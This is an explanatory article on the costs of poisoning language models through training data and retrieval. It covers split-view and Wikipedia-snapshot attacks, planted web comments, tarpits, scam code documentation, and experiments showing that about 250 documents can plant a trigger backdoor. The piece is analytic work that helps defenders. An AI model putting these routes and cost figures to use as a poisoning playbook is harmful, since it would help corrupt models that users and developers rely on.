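# What it costs to influence a language model through its data, from web crawl to retrieval

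## The stages of the pipeline and how an attacker's costs are counted

A large language model is a computer program that learns to write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection, most of which its developers take from the public web. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and many also search the web and read the results before answering a user's question. Strangers write much of the web, so they can try to influence an assistant by getting text into either its training data or what it reads when it answers. Both are forms of data poisoning, which means planting text so that a model that trains on it or reads it behaves as the planter wants.

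Most research on poisoning aims to show that some attack is possible, but many possible attacks never happen because nobody would gain enough from them. Security economists treat an attack as an expense, and ask what it costs and who pays for the damage. Doing the same for poisoning requires knowing the route text takes through the pipeline and having a unit for measuring the attacker's costs.

### From a web page to an answer

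If a stranger praises one brand in a comment under a small website's article about winter tyres, what has to happen before an assistant recommends that brand?

The site owner sets the first limits on an attacker by deciding whether the page takes comments, whether commenters must log in and how quickly spam is removed. If comments are open, anyone can write to the page. Text that members of the public post on sites they do not own, such as comments and wiki edits, is called user-generated content. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who can only post such content, cannot see the training data and does not know which pages will end up in it.

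Next, a crawler, which is a program that follows links around the web and saves copies of what it finds, has to fetch the page. Large AI companies may run their own crawlers, but open training collections mostly start from Common Crawl, a non-profit whose October 2026 archive contains 2.16 billion pages. Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that the archive is a sample that rarely covers a whole site, and that a site's owner can keep the crawler out with two lines in a file called robots.txt. Stegrell (2023), in *Mixture of questions*, asked on the organisation's mailing list how it picks websites, and Sebastian Nagel answered that a domain's rank in the web's link structure determines how many of its pages the crawler samples.

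The rank comes from a measure called harmonic centrality. A site's score is the sum, over every other site, of one divided by the number of links separating the two. Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* page describes this as harder to inflate with rings of spam pages than PageRank, an older measure that scores a page by the importance of the pages linking to it. An attacker who starts a new site therefore has to get links to it before the crawler collects much of it, while one who comments on a well-linked site benefits from its existing links. The page itself can be new. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 0.7 billion addresses that no earlier crawl had visited, about a third of that month's total.

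The crawler saves a page's code, including menus and scripts, and an extraction program reduces it to plain text. The model developer or the data provider chooses that program, and some attacks succeed or fail depending on the choice. Graf and colleagues found that comments usually sit in the saved code as ordinary text, and most of them survive extraction. Automated advertisements load later, through scripts that Common Crawl's crawler does not run, so an attacker who buys advertising space on the tyre page gets nothing into the corpus.

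Only the model developer controls filtering. Typical filters discard pages that are too short or repetitive, pages in the wrong language, near-copies of other pages, and pages that a small classifier scores as low quality. They remove junk well but can let through false text that is tidy and grammatical. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, ran deliberately wrong text and code through four public sets of filters and concluded that the filters judge a document by its format and do not check whether its content is correct.

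The chance that text planted on the web ends up in the final training corpus is its inclusion probability. Graf and colleagues write it as a product:

inclusion probability = chance that the page takes the text × chance that crawling and extraction keep it × chance that the filters pass it

Each factor assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. The product affects the attacker's cost because it determines how many attempts are needed. An attacker who wants *n* poisoned documents in the corpus has to try about *n*/*p* pages, where *p* is the probability that a page is included. If *p* were, hypothetically, one in a thousand, a hundred documents would take about a hundred thousand attempts.

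In pretraining, the developer trains the model on the whole corpus, adjusting its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, so that it predicts the text better. Outsiders add nothing at this stage, so an attack depends on how much poison is already in the corpus. The poison count is the absolute number of poisoned documents the model trains on. The poison rate is their share of all training documents or tokens, the word fragments a model works with. If an attack needs a certain rate, a larger corpus requires more poisoned documents. If it needs only a certain count, a larger corpus gives the developer no protection.

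After pretraining, a model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so developers fine-tune it, first on example instructions with good answers and then on people's judgements about which of several answers is best. Attackers have less access to this data than to pretraining data. In *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development*, He, Xing and colleagues (2025) point out that developers generate and label most of it under their own supervision. They complain that researchers often assume an attacker has access to the data without showing how anyone would get it. The complaint is fair, though it applies less to developers who take tuning data from outside. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, note that Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, offers more than 100,000 datasets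 for public use. Annotators can also influence the tuning data, as can whoever supplies the data when a company tunes a model for its own purposes.

Fine-tuning can also weaken poison from earlier stages. He et al. describe how later training on different data and objectives can dilute or overwrite it. In the larger models that Graf et al. trained, instruction tuning on clean data removed most of the effect of their pretraining poison.

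The tyre comment can also reach the model without training, through retrieval, which means fetching documents or web pages at answer time and giving them to the model to read. The company behind the assistant, together with the search engine it uses, controls which pages come back, but anyone with a public page can compete to be among them. Competition is weakest on obscure subjects. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the non-profit Global Disinformation Index, describes how models asked about a topic without mainstream coverage fetch whichever sites do cover it, and how propagandists build sites for that purpose. However, He and colleagues list access rules and encryption among the things that keep outsiders from writing to a company's internal document store.

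An attacker can add text only at the edges of the pipeline and can't ensure that it will be used. Zhang and colleagues point out that people who serve poison from their own web addresses control only what those addresses serve, while the corpus builder controls everything from crawling to admission.

### What attackers want, and who they are

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a chosen trigger, such as a rare phrase. This makes the backdoor hard to notice but also limits its use, since somebody has to include the trigger. Belief manipulation needs no trigger. It makes the model favour a claim, brand or narrative in ordinary use, so it can affect every user who raises the subject, but any of them can notice it. An attacker may instead want to degrade the model so that it writes faulty code or returns nonsense on some topic. Many people only want an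 assistant to name their product. They mostly work through retrieval and track the mention rate, which is the share of answers that name the entity they are promoting.

(Fendley and colleagues also count attacks in which someone tampers with the training procedure itself and hands over a finished, poisoned model. Such an attacker has already got inside the pipeline, and the economics of that are closer to fraud by a supplier.)

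Sellers have the plainest motive, which is to make money from people who believe an AI system's answer. Generative engine optimization (GEO) is the practice of writing and placing web content so that AI systems retrieve, cite or recommend it. Much of it is ordinary marketing, and a shop that improves its product page this way harms nobody. Common Crawl publishes a free guide for marketers on staying visible in "the crawl that trains" AI systems. Common Crawl also describes a free tool, covering roughly 18 million domains, that marketers use to look up the link ranks that determine how much of a site the crawler takes. Fraudsters make money with the same methods by planting fake reviews or false customer-service numbers.

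A state propagandist wants people to believe something and does not need to recoup the money spent persuading them. The usual example is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of pieces of Russian propaganda. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) calls the network "almost certainly intended" to shape the answers of certain language models, and reports finding its content in Common Crawl. That intention is an inference. But even if few people involved shared it, reaching the models would add almost nothing to the network's costs, because the same pages can serve human readers, search engines and models.

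Saboteurs want to harm AI companies, some because they object to companies taking their work for training, others because they object to AI in general. Zhang and colleagues, who collected 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities, separate tools that attack availability from tools that attack integrity. A tarpit attacks availability by leading a crawler through an endless maze of generated pages, which wastes its time and bandwidth. A poisoning service attacks integrity by feeding the crawler text and code that look normal but contain errors. Only 4.6% of the 3,312 anti-AI actions they identified involved data poisoning, a figure that excludes tools for altering images.

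Poison Fountain, one of these services, has a single developer who runs the generator and volunteers who forward crawlers to it from their websites. Between February and June 2026 the developer announced 11 new versions, each of which took effect on all those sites without the volunteers doing anything. This arrangement spreads the costs, because the developer does the writing once for all the sites and the volunteers supply the web pages. But the developer also wrote more than half of the posts in the service's forum, so there may be fewer volunteers than the activity there suggests.

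### The price of one changed answer

These attackers have little in common, and a measure that covers all of them has to be crude. Cost per changed answer is the total cost of an attack divided by the number of answers that differ because of it:

cost per changed answer = total cost ÷ (questions asked over the attack's lifetime × chance of exposure × chance that exposure changes the answer)

Suppose, using invented figures, that the tyre promoter spends 100 dollars and that users ask assistants 10,000 relevant questions while the planted comment is up. The comment reaches the model in 40% of those cases, and when it does, it changes the answer half the time. The promoter therefore changes 10,000 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 2,000 answers, at 5 cents each. If the site owner deletes the comment a tenth of the way through that period, users ask only 1,000 of those questions while it is up, and the promoter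 changes 200 answers at 50 cents each.

The total cost should cover everything the attacker pays for, including writing, accounts, hosting, links, testing and failed attempts. If a hundred thousand attempts produced a hundred documents, the cost of all hundred thousand counts. Counting only the successful comment is an easy mistake, and it makes the price far too low.

An attack's reach is the number of answers it can affect. It depends on how many people use the affected systems, how often they ask about the subject and how long the attack lasts. A backdoor can affect only the answers to prompts that contain its trigger, and there may be just a handful of those.

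Exposure means different things at different stages. In retrieval it is the exposure rate, the share of runs in which search returns the planted text to the model, and each question is a new chance for that to happen. The rate can vary a great deal with who is asking. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants around the 2026 Latvian parliamentary election. Of the Russian-language answers, 34.6% cited sources that hostile states own or influence, compared with 9.8% of the English ones and 4.0% of the Latvian ones. A citation does not prove that the source changed the answer, but the same spending on the same pages gets a propagandist more exposure in Russian.

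For poison in the weights, exposure means inclusion in training, which is decided once for all the questions. With the tyre figures, the promoter has a 0.4 chance of changing 5,000 answers and a 0.6 chance of changing none. The average is still 2,000, so the formula gives the same 5 cents, but the result is much less predictable than if exposure were decided separately for each question. Planting many copies makes the result more predictable but costs more.

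The last factor is the easiest to overstate. If the assistant would have recommended the brand anyway, the comment had no effect, even if the answer names the brand prominently. Measuring this factor requires comparing the poisoned system with the same system without the poison, which is why Graf and colleagues compared each poisoned model with a clean one of the same size.

Researchers who study poisoning already report numbers for these terms, though rarely in dollars. Fendley and colleagues define an attack's success rate, its persistence (how well the effect survives further training, defences or a new task) and its efficiency (how much success it gets from how much poisoned data). These bear on the last factor, the lifetime and the cost, respectively. Work on software flaws has used a similar formula. In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro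 (2026) divide the cost of producing and checking bug reports by the number of reports times the share that turn out to be genuine. They also warn against confusing what something costs to produce with what a buyer will pay for it. The same distinction applies here, because 5 cents is the promoter's cost, and an agency might charge a client far more, as real prices for manipulation suggest.

Cost per changed answer also doesn't measure how much each change matters. A changed answer may change nobody's mind, and ten thousand answers that mention a tyre brand may be worth less than one that puts a flaw in a bank's software. The measure hardly applies to a saboteur who only wants to waste a crawler's bandwidth.

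### When an attack pays

An attack is worth making when

expected gain > cost + expected penalty

where the expected penalty is the chance of getting caught multiplied by what follows. Say one in 200 of the changed answers sells a set of tyres on which the promoter makes 20 dollars. The 2,000 answers then bring in 200 dollars against a cost of 100. A 1% chance of a 5,000-dollar fine takes off another 50 and leaves the promoter ahead by 50 dollars. At a 3% chance the penalty comes to 150 dollars, and the attack loses money even though it works exactly as well as before.

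Defenders can therefore also deter attackers without changing models or filters, by making arrest more likely. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist who helped found security economics, thought they neglected this. According to his *Security Economics* (2012), the Rustock network of hijacked computers sent about a third of the world's spam in 2010 and made its operators about $3.5 million, while fighting spam cost the world about $1 billion. Rustock's share of that cost works out to roughly a hundred dollars for each dollar its operators made. Anderson wanted the police to arrest more of the few gangs responsible, and noted that they got £20 million of an extra £650 million that Britain set aside for cyber-security.

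How far that carries over to poisoning depends on the attacker. A tyre dealer has a name, a bank account and a search ranking to lose. A propagandist on a government's payroll has little to fear from a foreign court, so the penalty term is close to zero. Saboteurs are somewhere in between. They aren't after money, so a fine that would make the attack unprofitable for a seller may only convince them that they have hurt the target.

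### Who could stop it, and who pays

The condition for profit explains why people attack, but not why others leave systems open to attack. The usual explanation comes from Anderson's 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard*, which argues that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. Its example is cash-machine fraud. When a customer disputed a withdrawal in the United States, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, so banks grew careless and epidemics of fraud followed. American banks spent less on security than the European ones and suffered much less fraud, because they had a reason to spend the money well. Anderson's general rule is that problems arise when the party able to protect a system is not the one who suffers when protection fails.

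Anderson cites the other well-known example, which comes from the economist Hal Varian. A computer user might happily pay 100 dollars for software that protects their own machine, but would hardly pay 1 dollar to stop attackers from using that machine against Amazon or Microsoft.

The owner of the tyre website is in that position. Requiring a login to comment would be a little trouble for the owner and would drive away some readers, while the benefit would go to strangers who ask an assistant about tyres a year later. Graf and colleagues observe that site owners have their own reasons to remove bad comments, since readers dislike spam. But that gives owners no reason to remove a polite, relevant comment praising one brand, because it doesn't annoy readers.

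When manipulated training data leads a model to recommend the wrong tyres, the user who buys them bears part of the loss and can do nothing about the data. The model developer bears the rest, through embarrassment and lost users, and is better placed than anyone to filter the data. Common Crawl bears none of the loss, because it gives its archive away and doesn't serve the model's users.

Users also cannot easily reward a careful developer. Anderson borrows an argument from the economist George Akerlof about used cars. Suppose half the cars on a market are good and worth 3,000 dollars, the other half are bad and worth 1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers offer 2,000, the owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, and soon only bad cars are for sale, at 1,000. A customer choosing between two assistants also cannot tell how well each developer cleaned its data, so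 a developer who spends more on cleaning may not be able to charge for it.

Varian proposed that network operators bear the cost of attacks launched from hijacked computers on their networks. The operators could then press their users to install protection or supply it themselves. The nearest counterparts here are the companies that run comment software for many sites. They could change the defaults on all those sites at once, but a poisoned answer currently costs them nothing.

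## Measurements of what it takes to get text into a training corpus

Most early papers on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already alter the training data and studied the damage that followed. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined how an outsider could get data in, and was the first paper to put a price on it. The price was 60 dollars for control of a small share of an image dataset, whereas somebody like the tyre promoter wants to plant text.

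### Buying expired addresses

Makers of large image datasets usually publish an index instead of the pictures themselves, because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Each entry holds a picture's web address and a caption, and everyone who wants the dataset downloads the pictures from the original websites, perhaps years later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone can buy them and serve different pictures at the old addresses, under the same captions. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's maker and the people who download it later see different things at the same address.

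"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates the cost of controlling images in a dataset by buying the expired domains that host them. The estimate comes from a 2022 check of every domain in ten datasets, with the expired domains that a registrar had for sale ranked by images per dollar. In LAION-400M, which lists 408 million captioned images, control of 0.01% of the images, or about 40,800, cost at most 60 dollars a year, or 0.15 cents each. A budget of 1,000 dollars bought control of at least 0.05%, or 204,000 images, at up to half a cent each. The price per image rises because the domains with the most images per dollar are bought first.

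Six of the ten datasets show the range (the figures in the last two columns are minimums):

| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
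| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |

Older datasets tend to have more links to expired domains, but new datasets have them too. Collecting COYO-700M took nearly a year, and on the day it was released, someone could already have gained control of 0.1% of its images by buying expired domains for under $1,000.

The purchase is worthless if nobody downloads the dataset any more. To find out, the researchers bought six domains from each dataset and logged about 15 million requests a month. About 77% of the traffic carried the signature of the most popular program for downloading such datasets, but ordinary crawlers and other visitors turned up too. They counted a download only if a single internet address fetched at least 90% of the pictures they controlled in a dataset and spent at least half its requests on them. More than 800 downloads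 passed this test. (The paper gives the logging period as twelve months in one place and six in another, so the monthly rate is a little uncertain.)

The researchers also looked for earlier attacks by searching for domains that had changed owners and now served different images. They found one such domain in CC-3M, but its new owner was a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. They found none in LAION-400M, though they could inspect only a sample of the millions of domains with altered images. The attack was cheap and had been possible for years, but there was no sign that anyone had used it. This is consistent with the incentives, since the $60 buys only inclusion in the dataset and an attacker would still need a way to benefit.

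Since then, the makers of six datasets have published cryptographic hashes, so anyone who downloads the images can check whether they have changed. Three more image indexes were released without hashes in 2023, after the warning. Reviewers for the conference that accepted the paper complained that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. The researchers replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked these checks.

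The bigger limitation is that text corpora mostly store the text itself, as Common Crawl does, so buying a domain after the crawl changes nothing in the archive. The domain may still be useful for the next crawl, because it keeps its link rank as long as other sites link to it. But nobody has shown that 60 dollars' worth of old domains would be enough to supply 0.01% of a text corpus.

### Racing Wikipedia's snapshots

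Wikipedia forbids crawlers from scraping its live site and instead publishes snapshots for people to download, twice a month for the English edition. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a bad edit that is live when the snapshot program copies the article stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues call an edit made just before the article is copied a frontrunning attack, and estimate that such attacks could poison 6.5% of English articles.

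The estimate depends on how well an attacker can predict when an article will be copied and on how long a bad edit lasts. The copying program works through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, taking nearly a day. From the previous snapshot, the researchers could predict when it would reach an article, mostly to within 30 minutes. They didn't know the exact copying times, which added about another 30 minutes of uncertainty. In 18 months of edits, about 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit they undid.

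A bad edit fails if it comes after the copying or if an editor removes it first, so

share poisoned = average over all articles of (1 if the edit beats the copying, otherwise 0) × (1 − chance that an editor reverts it before the copying)

The calculation used the least favorable copying time for the attacker in each factor, the earliest possible in the first and the latest possible in the second. With the best choice of how early to edit, the average was 6.5%. This is far below 32% partly because every doubtful case counted as a failure.

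The 6.5% figure is a cautious estimate of the chance that one edit reaches the snapshot. At that rate, an attacker would have to edit about 15 articles for each one that gets in, and could improve the odds by repeating an edit that somebody had reverted. The figure is also an upper limit on the share of Wikipedia an attacker could alter in the snapshot, and no attacker is likely to get near it. It is an average over all articles, so an attacker would have to vandalise the whole encyclopedia in about a day to achieve it. The researchers acknowledge that their calculation leaves out Wikipedia's limits on how fast people can edit and its bans on vandals' addresses. They made no edits themselves, for ethical reasons, so nobody knows how soon the bans would come.

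The researchers repeated the calculation for 35 other languages and found 22 easier to poison than English. The estimates range from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. A small Wikipedia takes less time to copy and changes less between snapshots, so its copying times are easier to predict. These figures are rougher than the English one because the researchers identified reversions by typical words in the edit comments, and none of them actively contributed to any of these Wikipedias. The same edit limits apply to these figures.

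How much this matters depends on how heavily a model relies on Wikipedia. Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words in the training data for BERT, an influential language model from 2018. According to Graf and colleagues, it makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open training corpus from the Allen Institute for AI. Many developers give Wikipedia extra weight in training, so its influence is larger than its share of documents.

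Someone who follows Wikipedia's rules doesn't have to time an edit to a snapshot, because the text can stay up through one snapshot after another. *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) describes a loose group of volunteers who made 125 edits to 115 articles, adding sourced facts about animal welfare to pages on subjects such as fast-food chains. It would be unfair to call the volunteers attackers, since their additions are factual and follow editorial policy, but they do want to change how models treat a subject. The method takes volunteers' time. Brazilek and colleagues measured an effect on small models that they trained on the edits, and assumed that the edits also reach the corpora of larger models, which is fair for any model whose developer takes a later snapshot. A seller would have more trouble with this method, because editors dislike advertising.

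### Comments on other people's pages

The rest of the web is far larger than Wikipedia and has no single group of editors watching it. Graf and colleagues tried to measure how much of it a commenter could get into a corpus. Their method, HalfLife, estimates the three factors of the inclusion probability one at a time.

Researchers began with 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl and found comment software on 3.4% of them. They replaced the existing comments in the stored pages with poisoned ones averaging 37.5 words, and posted nothing on real websites. They then extracted the plain text from the pages, and 71.9% of the planted comments survived this step. Finally, they ran the pages through the filters used to produce Dolma 3.

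| Step | Share that passes | Share of all crawled pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The planted comment survives extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and so on | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The three filters together pass 5.5% of the pages. Multiplying the figures for all the stages gives 0.13% for the whole chain, although the paper's introduction reports 0.15%.

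Most of this loss has little to do with the poison. Pages that kept their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, only slightly more often than pages with planted comments. The researchers also had a language model rewrite the planted comments over several rounds, telling it each time which ones had passed, but the survival rate did not rise significantly. This is unsurprising because the filters apply to whole pages, and a comment is usually a small part of a page.

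The 0.13% is the chance for a page picked at random from the crawl. An attacker such as the tyre promoter would look for pages with a comment box. On those pages the first factor is 1, so the chance of inclusion is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%.

An attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents, the number that was enough in a backdoor experiment that Graf and colleagues cite, would need nearly 190,000 pages at a success rate of 0.13% per page. Only about 6,300 of those pages have comments, and a program can skip the others at almost no cost. If writing and posting a comment cost an assumed one cent, the 250 documents would cost 63 dollars. The attacker could also plan for the language filter by commenting only on English pages. That might get about 10% of the comments into the corpus, if those pages do as well as the average at the other steps.

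Account requirements also make it harder to add text through comments. In an appendix, Graf and colleagues count 372,883 pages with comments, of which 84,429 (23%) accept posts from people without an account. These counts don't match the smaller sample in the main text, so the proportion is only a rough guide. Requiring an account doesn't stop an attacker, but getting one could easily cost more than posting the comment.

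The biggest gap in the estimate is that all the posting was simulated. The researchers tested automated posting only on their own copies of WordPress, with its default settings, which allow anonymous comments. They acknowledge that a real site may have spam protection that doesn't show in the stored page. Its owner may also delete the comment before a crawler arrives, and the crawler may not return to that page, since each crawl only samples the web. HalfLife starts from pages that Common Crawl has already collected, so it leaves out this last risk. For an attacker who comments on any page they find, 4% is probably too high.

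Graf and colleagues also point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the first counts pages before filtering and the second counts documents after it. The 0.13% figure also assumes an attacker who comments on every page that has comments, or about 73 million pages in an archive the size of October 2026's. Like the 6.5% for Wikipedia, it measures how much is exposed and is little help in predicting what anyone would do.

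### Why advertisements fail

Graf and colleagues also studied advertising as a potentially simpler way to place text on other people's sites, since there is a market for it and no moderator to get past. They ran the same analysis on programmatic adverts, which an automated auction picks while a page is loading, and found no text adverts in over a million advertising slots on 330,567 stored pages. Of those slots, 92.9% held only an empty placeholder, and a few held image banners.

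Some other crawlers do run the scripts that fill these slots, so the researchers loaded 10,000 of the pages again in a real browser, and most of the slots filled. In 75.9% of cases, the advert sat in a sealed frame, a separate page inside the page whose contents the browser hides from the surrounding site. Browsers seal these frames for security reasons unrelated to language models. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but advertisers had written none of it. About two thirds was Google's automatic list of suggested topics, and the rest was stray program code.

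The analysis leaves out sponsored articles and adverts that a publisher sells directly. A sponsored article about winter tyres is ordinary text, so it could well survive extraction. But the promoter would have to buy such articles from each publisher separately, and any of them could refuse.

### How much depends on the filters

HalfLife's estimate is based on one set of filters. Zhang and colleagues ran the same documents through the filters of three other open text collections, FineWeb, C4 and DCLM, all drawn from Common Crawl. They tested ordinary web pages, text from Poison Fountain, and pages from the tarpits Nepenthes and Iocaine. The table gives the share that passed the filters.

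| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes pages built from web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine pages | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

The survival rate of an ordinary page varies by a factor of more than 70 between C4 and DCLM. HalfLife's 5.5% is close to the FineWeb figure, but an attacker would have to post many times as many comments to get the same number through filters like DCLM's. The large commercial developers don't publish their filters, so no one outside those companies can work out beforehand how many comments an attack on one of their models would take.

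Poison Fountain's text passed the filters more often than the average web page in two of the three collections, partly because it is in English, while only 28.1% of the unfiltered pages were. Most of the rejected text failed a rule that most words must contain a letter. The text imitates technical documentation, which is full of numbers and symbols, and the rule removed genuine documentation even more often.

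Page format can matter more than meaning in getting text past filters. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt a blogger's home-made tarpit and filled it with computer-generated nonsense, 91.9% of which survived FineWeb's filters. A small change to the punctuation cut that to 16.4%. The owner of a page can therefore adjust the features that filters measure, which a commenter mostly can't do.

### What crawlers have already collected

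All these survival rates come from simulations. Zhang and colleagues also searched Common Crawl's archive for real output from anti-AI tools at eight web addresses that Reddit users had disclosed. They found output from three of the addresses, totaling 564 distinct documents archived between January and June 2026: 495 from Nepenthes, 55 from the blogger's tarpit and 14 from Poison Fountain.

Poison Fountain's 14 documents in six months are few for a service that produces new text for every request at almost no cost. How often crawlers request pages limits how much text it can supply. The other five addresses had nothing in the archive, for ordinary reasons. One blocked AI crawlers, for example, and another returned only "too many requests" errors. A third was a copy of Poison Fountain run by someone else, and Common Crawl had never visited it. The tools' developers ran all three successful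 addresses themselves.

This count doesn't show how much of the poison AI companies have. Their own crawlers may visit these addresses far more often, and the companies don't publish what they fetch. The count also leaves out volunteers who never mentioned their sites on Reddit.

A page in the crawl archive may not make it into a training corpus, so the researchers checked whether the Nepenthes pages had reached FineWeb. They searched the more than 443 million FineWeb documents that come from two of the 2025 crawls. Those crawls had picked up 36 Nepenthes pages, one of which was in FineWeb. That page is gibberish about the Red Sox and the population of Las Vegas, and FineWeb's language filter had scored it as English with 98.5% confidence.

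One page in 36, or 2.8%, reached the released corpus, and 3.0% of archived Nepenthes pages survived when Zhang and colleagues ran them through their own reconstruction of FineWeb's filters. A single page is weak evidence, but it shows that planted text can get from a website into a released corpus, and the rate is about what the simulation predicts. This also makes the simulated filtering in HalfLife somewhat more believable. It isn't evidence for the posting step, because the owner of a tarpit needs nobody's permission to publish.

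### Code and developer documentation

Code enters training corpora by a different route, because developers collect much of it from public repositories on sites such as GitHub, where anyone can open an account and upload files. Filters for code also let much more through. Zhang and colleagues ran Poison Fountain's code through the filters of StarCoder2, an open code model, and 93.6% passed, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered GitHub code. Three annotators had checked a sample of the poisoned code by hand and found errors in 66.5% of the files. Of the files that passed the filters, 65.2% had errors, so filtering barely lowered the error rate.

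A code file that reaches the filters therefore has a far better chance of inclusion than a web comment. The 93.6% figure applies only if somebody has uploaded the code to a repository and the developer collects from that repository, and the study measures neither step. Hostile code can sit on GitHub unnoticed. *MalTotal* (2026), which tests a detector for malicious repositories, reports 564 that nobody had previously identified, including some that steal passwords and some that secretly mine cryptocurrency. (The number matches the 564 archived documents by coincidence.) The attackers were targeting people who download and run the code, and *MalTotal* doesn't check whether any of it reached a training corpus.

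Dataset hubs such as Hugging Face are also open to uploads, but an inclusion rate means little there because a dataset enters a corpus only if a developer picks it, whereas a web page can enter without anyone choosing it.

Planted developer material appears to have reached commercial models, though the evidence is indirect. In November 2024 a user asked ChatGPT for a cryptocurrency trading script and lost about $2,500 because the script sent the user's wallet key to a fraudulent web address. Chen, Saba and colleagues (2025) report in *Scam2Prompt* that the thieves had spread documentation for that address across GitHub, Stack Exchange, Medium and Postman, a site for developers. The researchers then had language models turn known scam pages into ordinary programming requests, and gave the requests to four models without web search. On average, 4.24% of the resulting programs contained a malicious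 address.

Chen and colleagues collected 1,377 requests that had led all four models to produce malicious code and tried them on seven models from 2025, which produced malicious code between 12.9% and 47.3% of the time. Those rates are high partly because the researchers had selected requests that had already worked. They conclude that scammers have contaminated training data on a large scale. This is the most likely explanation for many of the addresses, but a model can also make up a plausible address that a scammer happens to own, and nobody outside the companies can search the training data to tell which happened. The number of pages the scammers had to plant is also unclear, so neither the probability of inclusion nor the price can be estimated from these results.

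## Pretraining experiments on how much poisoned text changes a model

Poisoned text helps an attacker only if there is enough of it in the corpus to change the model. Researchers used to state the amount as a share of the corpus, called the poison rate, which was often 0.1%. In a hypothetical corpus of 10 trillion tokens, that is 10 billion tokens, or about 200 million comments of the length that Graf and colleagues tested. An attacker would need far less text if a fixed number of poisoned samples were enough regardless of corpus size.

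### Backdoors from 250 documents

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch to find out whether the rate or the count of poisoned documents matters. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). The researchers trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each corpus and ran every combination three times with different random seeds.

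Each poisoned document consisted of a snippet of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred tokens of random gibberish. A model that learns the pattern writes gibberish when the prompt contains the trigger and behaves normally otherwise. Few attackers would want this behavior, but researchers can measure it during pretraining, before the model has learned to follow instructions.

The researchers measured the backdoor's effect by perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is to a language model. A perplexity of 50 means that the model gave each token roughly a 1-in-50 chance. The researchers had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger. They counted the backdoor as working if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, an increase at which the text had noticeably degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase passed 200 at every model size. The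 attack failed with 100 documents, so the threshold for this backdoor lies between 100 and 250.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's standard corpus and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Dilution made little difference for the two smallest models, which were about as easy to poison with double the usual clean data as with half. Comparing models of the same size matters because a bigger model might learn more from each example, which would hide a real effect of dilution.

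Souly and colleagues tested a second behaviour on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers published intermediate versions. They resumed its training from the halfway point and added texts that changed from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The amount of earlier clean training didn't matter. Versions that had completed a quarter, half or nearly all of their training each learned to switch languages from about four batches made up entirely of poisoned texts.

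Four of those batches hold about 4,100 examples, far more than 250, so the number of poisoned examples needed varies by behaviour. Part of the gap probably comes from packing many poisoned examples into each batch, since the model needed more of them when they were packed more densely. The researchers suspect that the number of separate updates matters, because a model adjusts its weights once per batch. If so, poison would work better scattered thinly through a huge corpus, which is how it would arrive from the web.

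The German backdoor weakened slowly over at least 1,700 further steps of clean training, at a speed that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. Targeted fine-tuning on 2,000 German questions with English answers worked much better and almost eliminated the backdoor. The researchers did not put the gibberish models through chat tuning, so the 250-document result describes raw models, which few people use.

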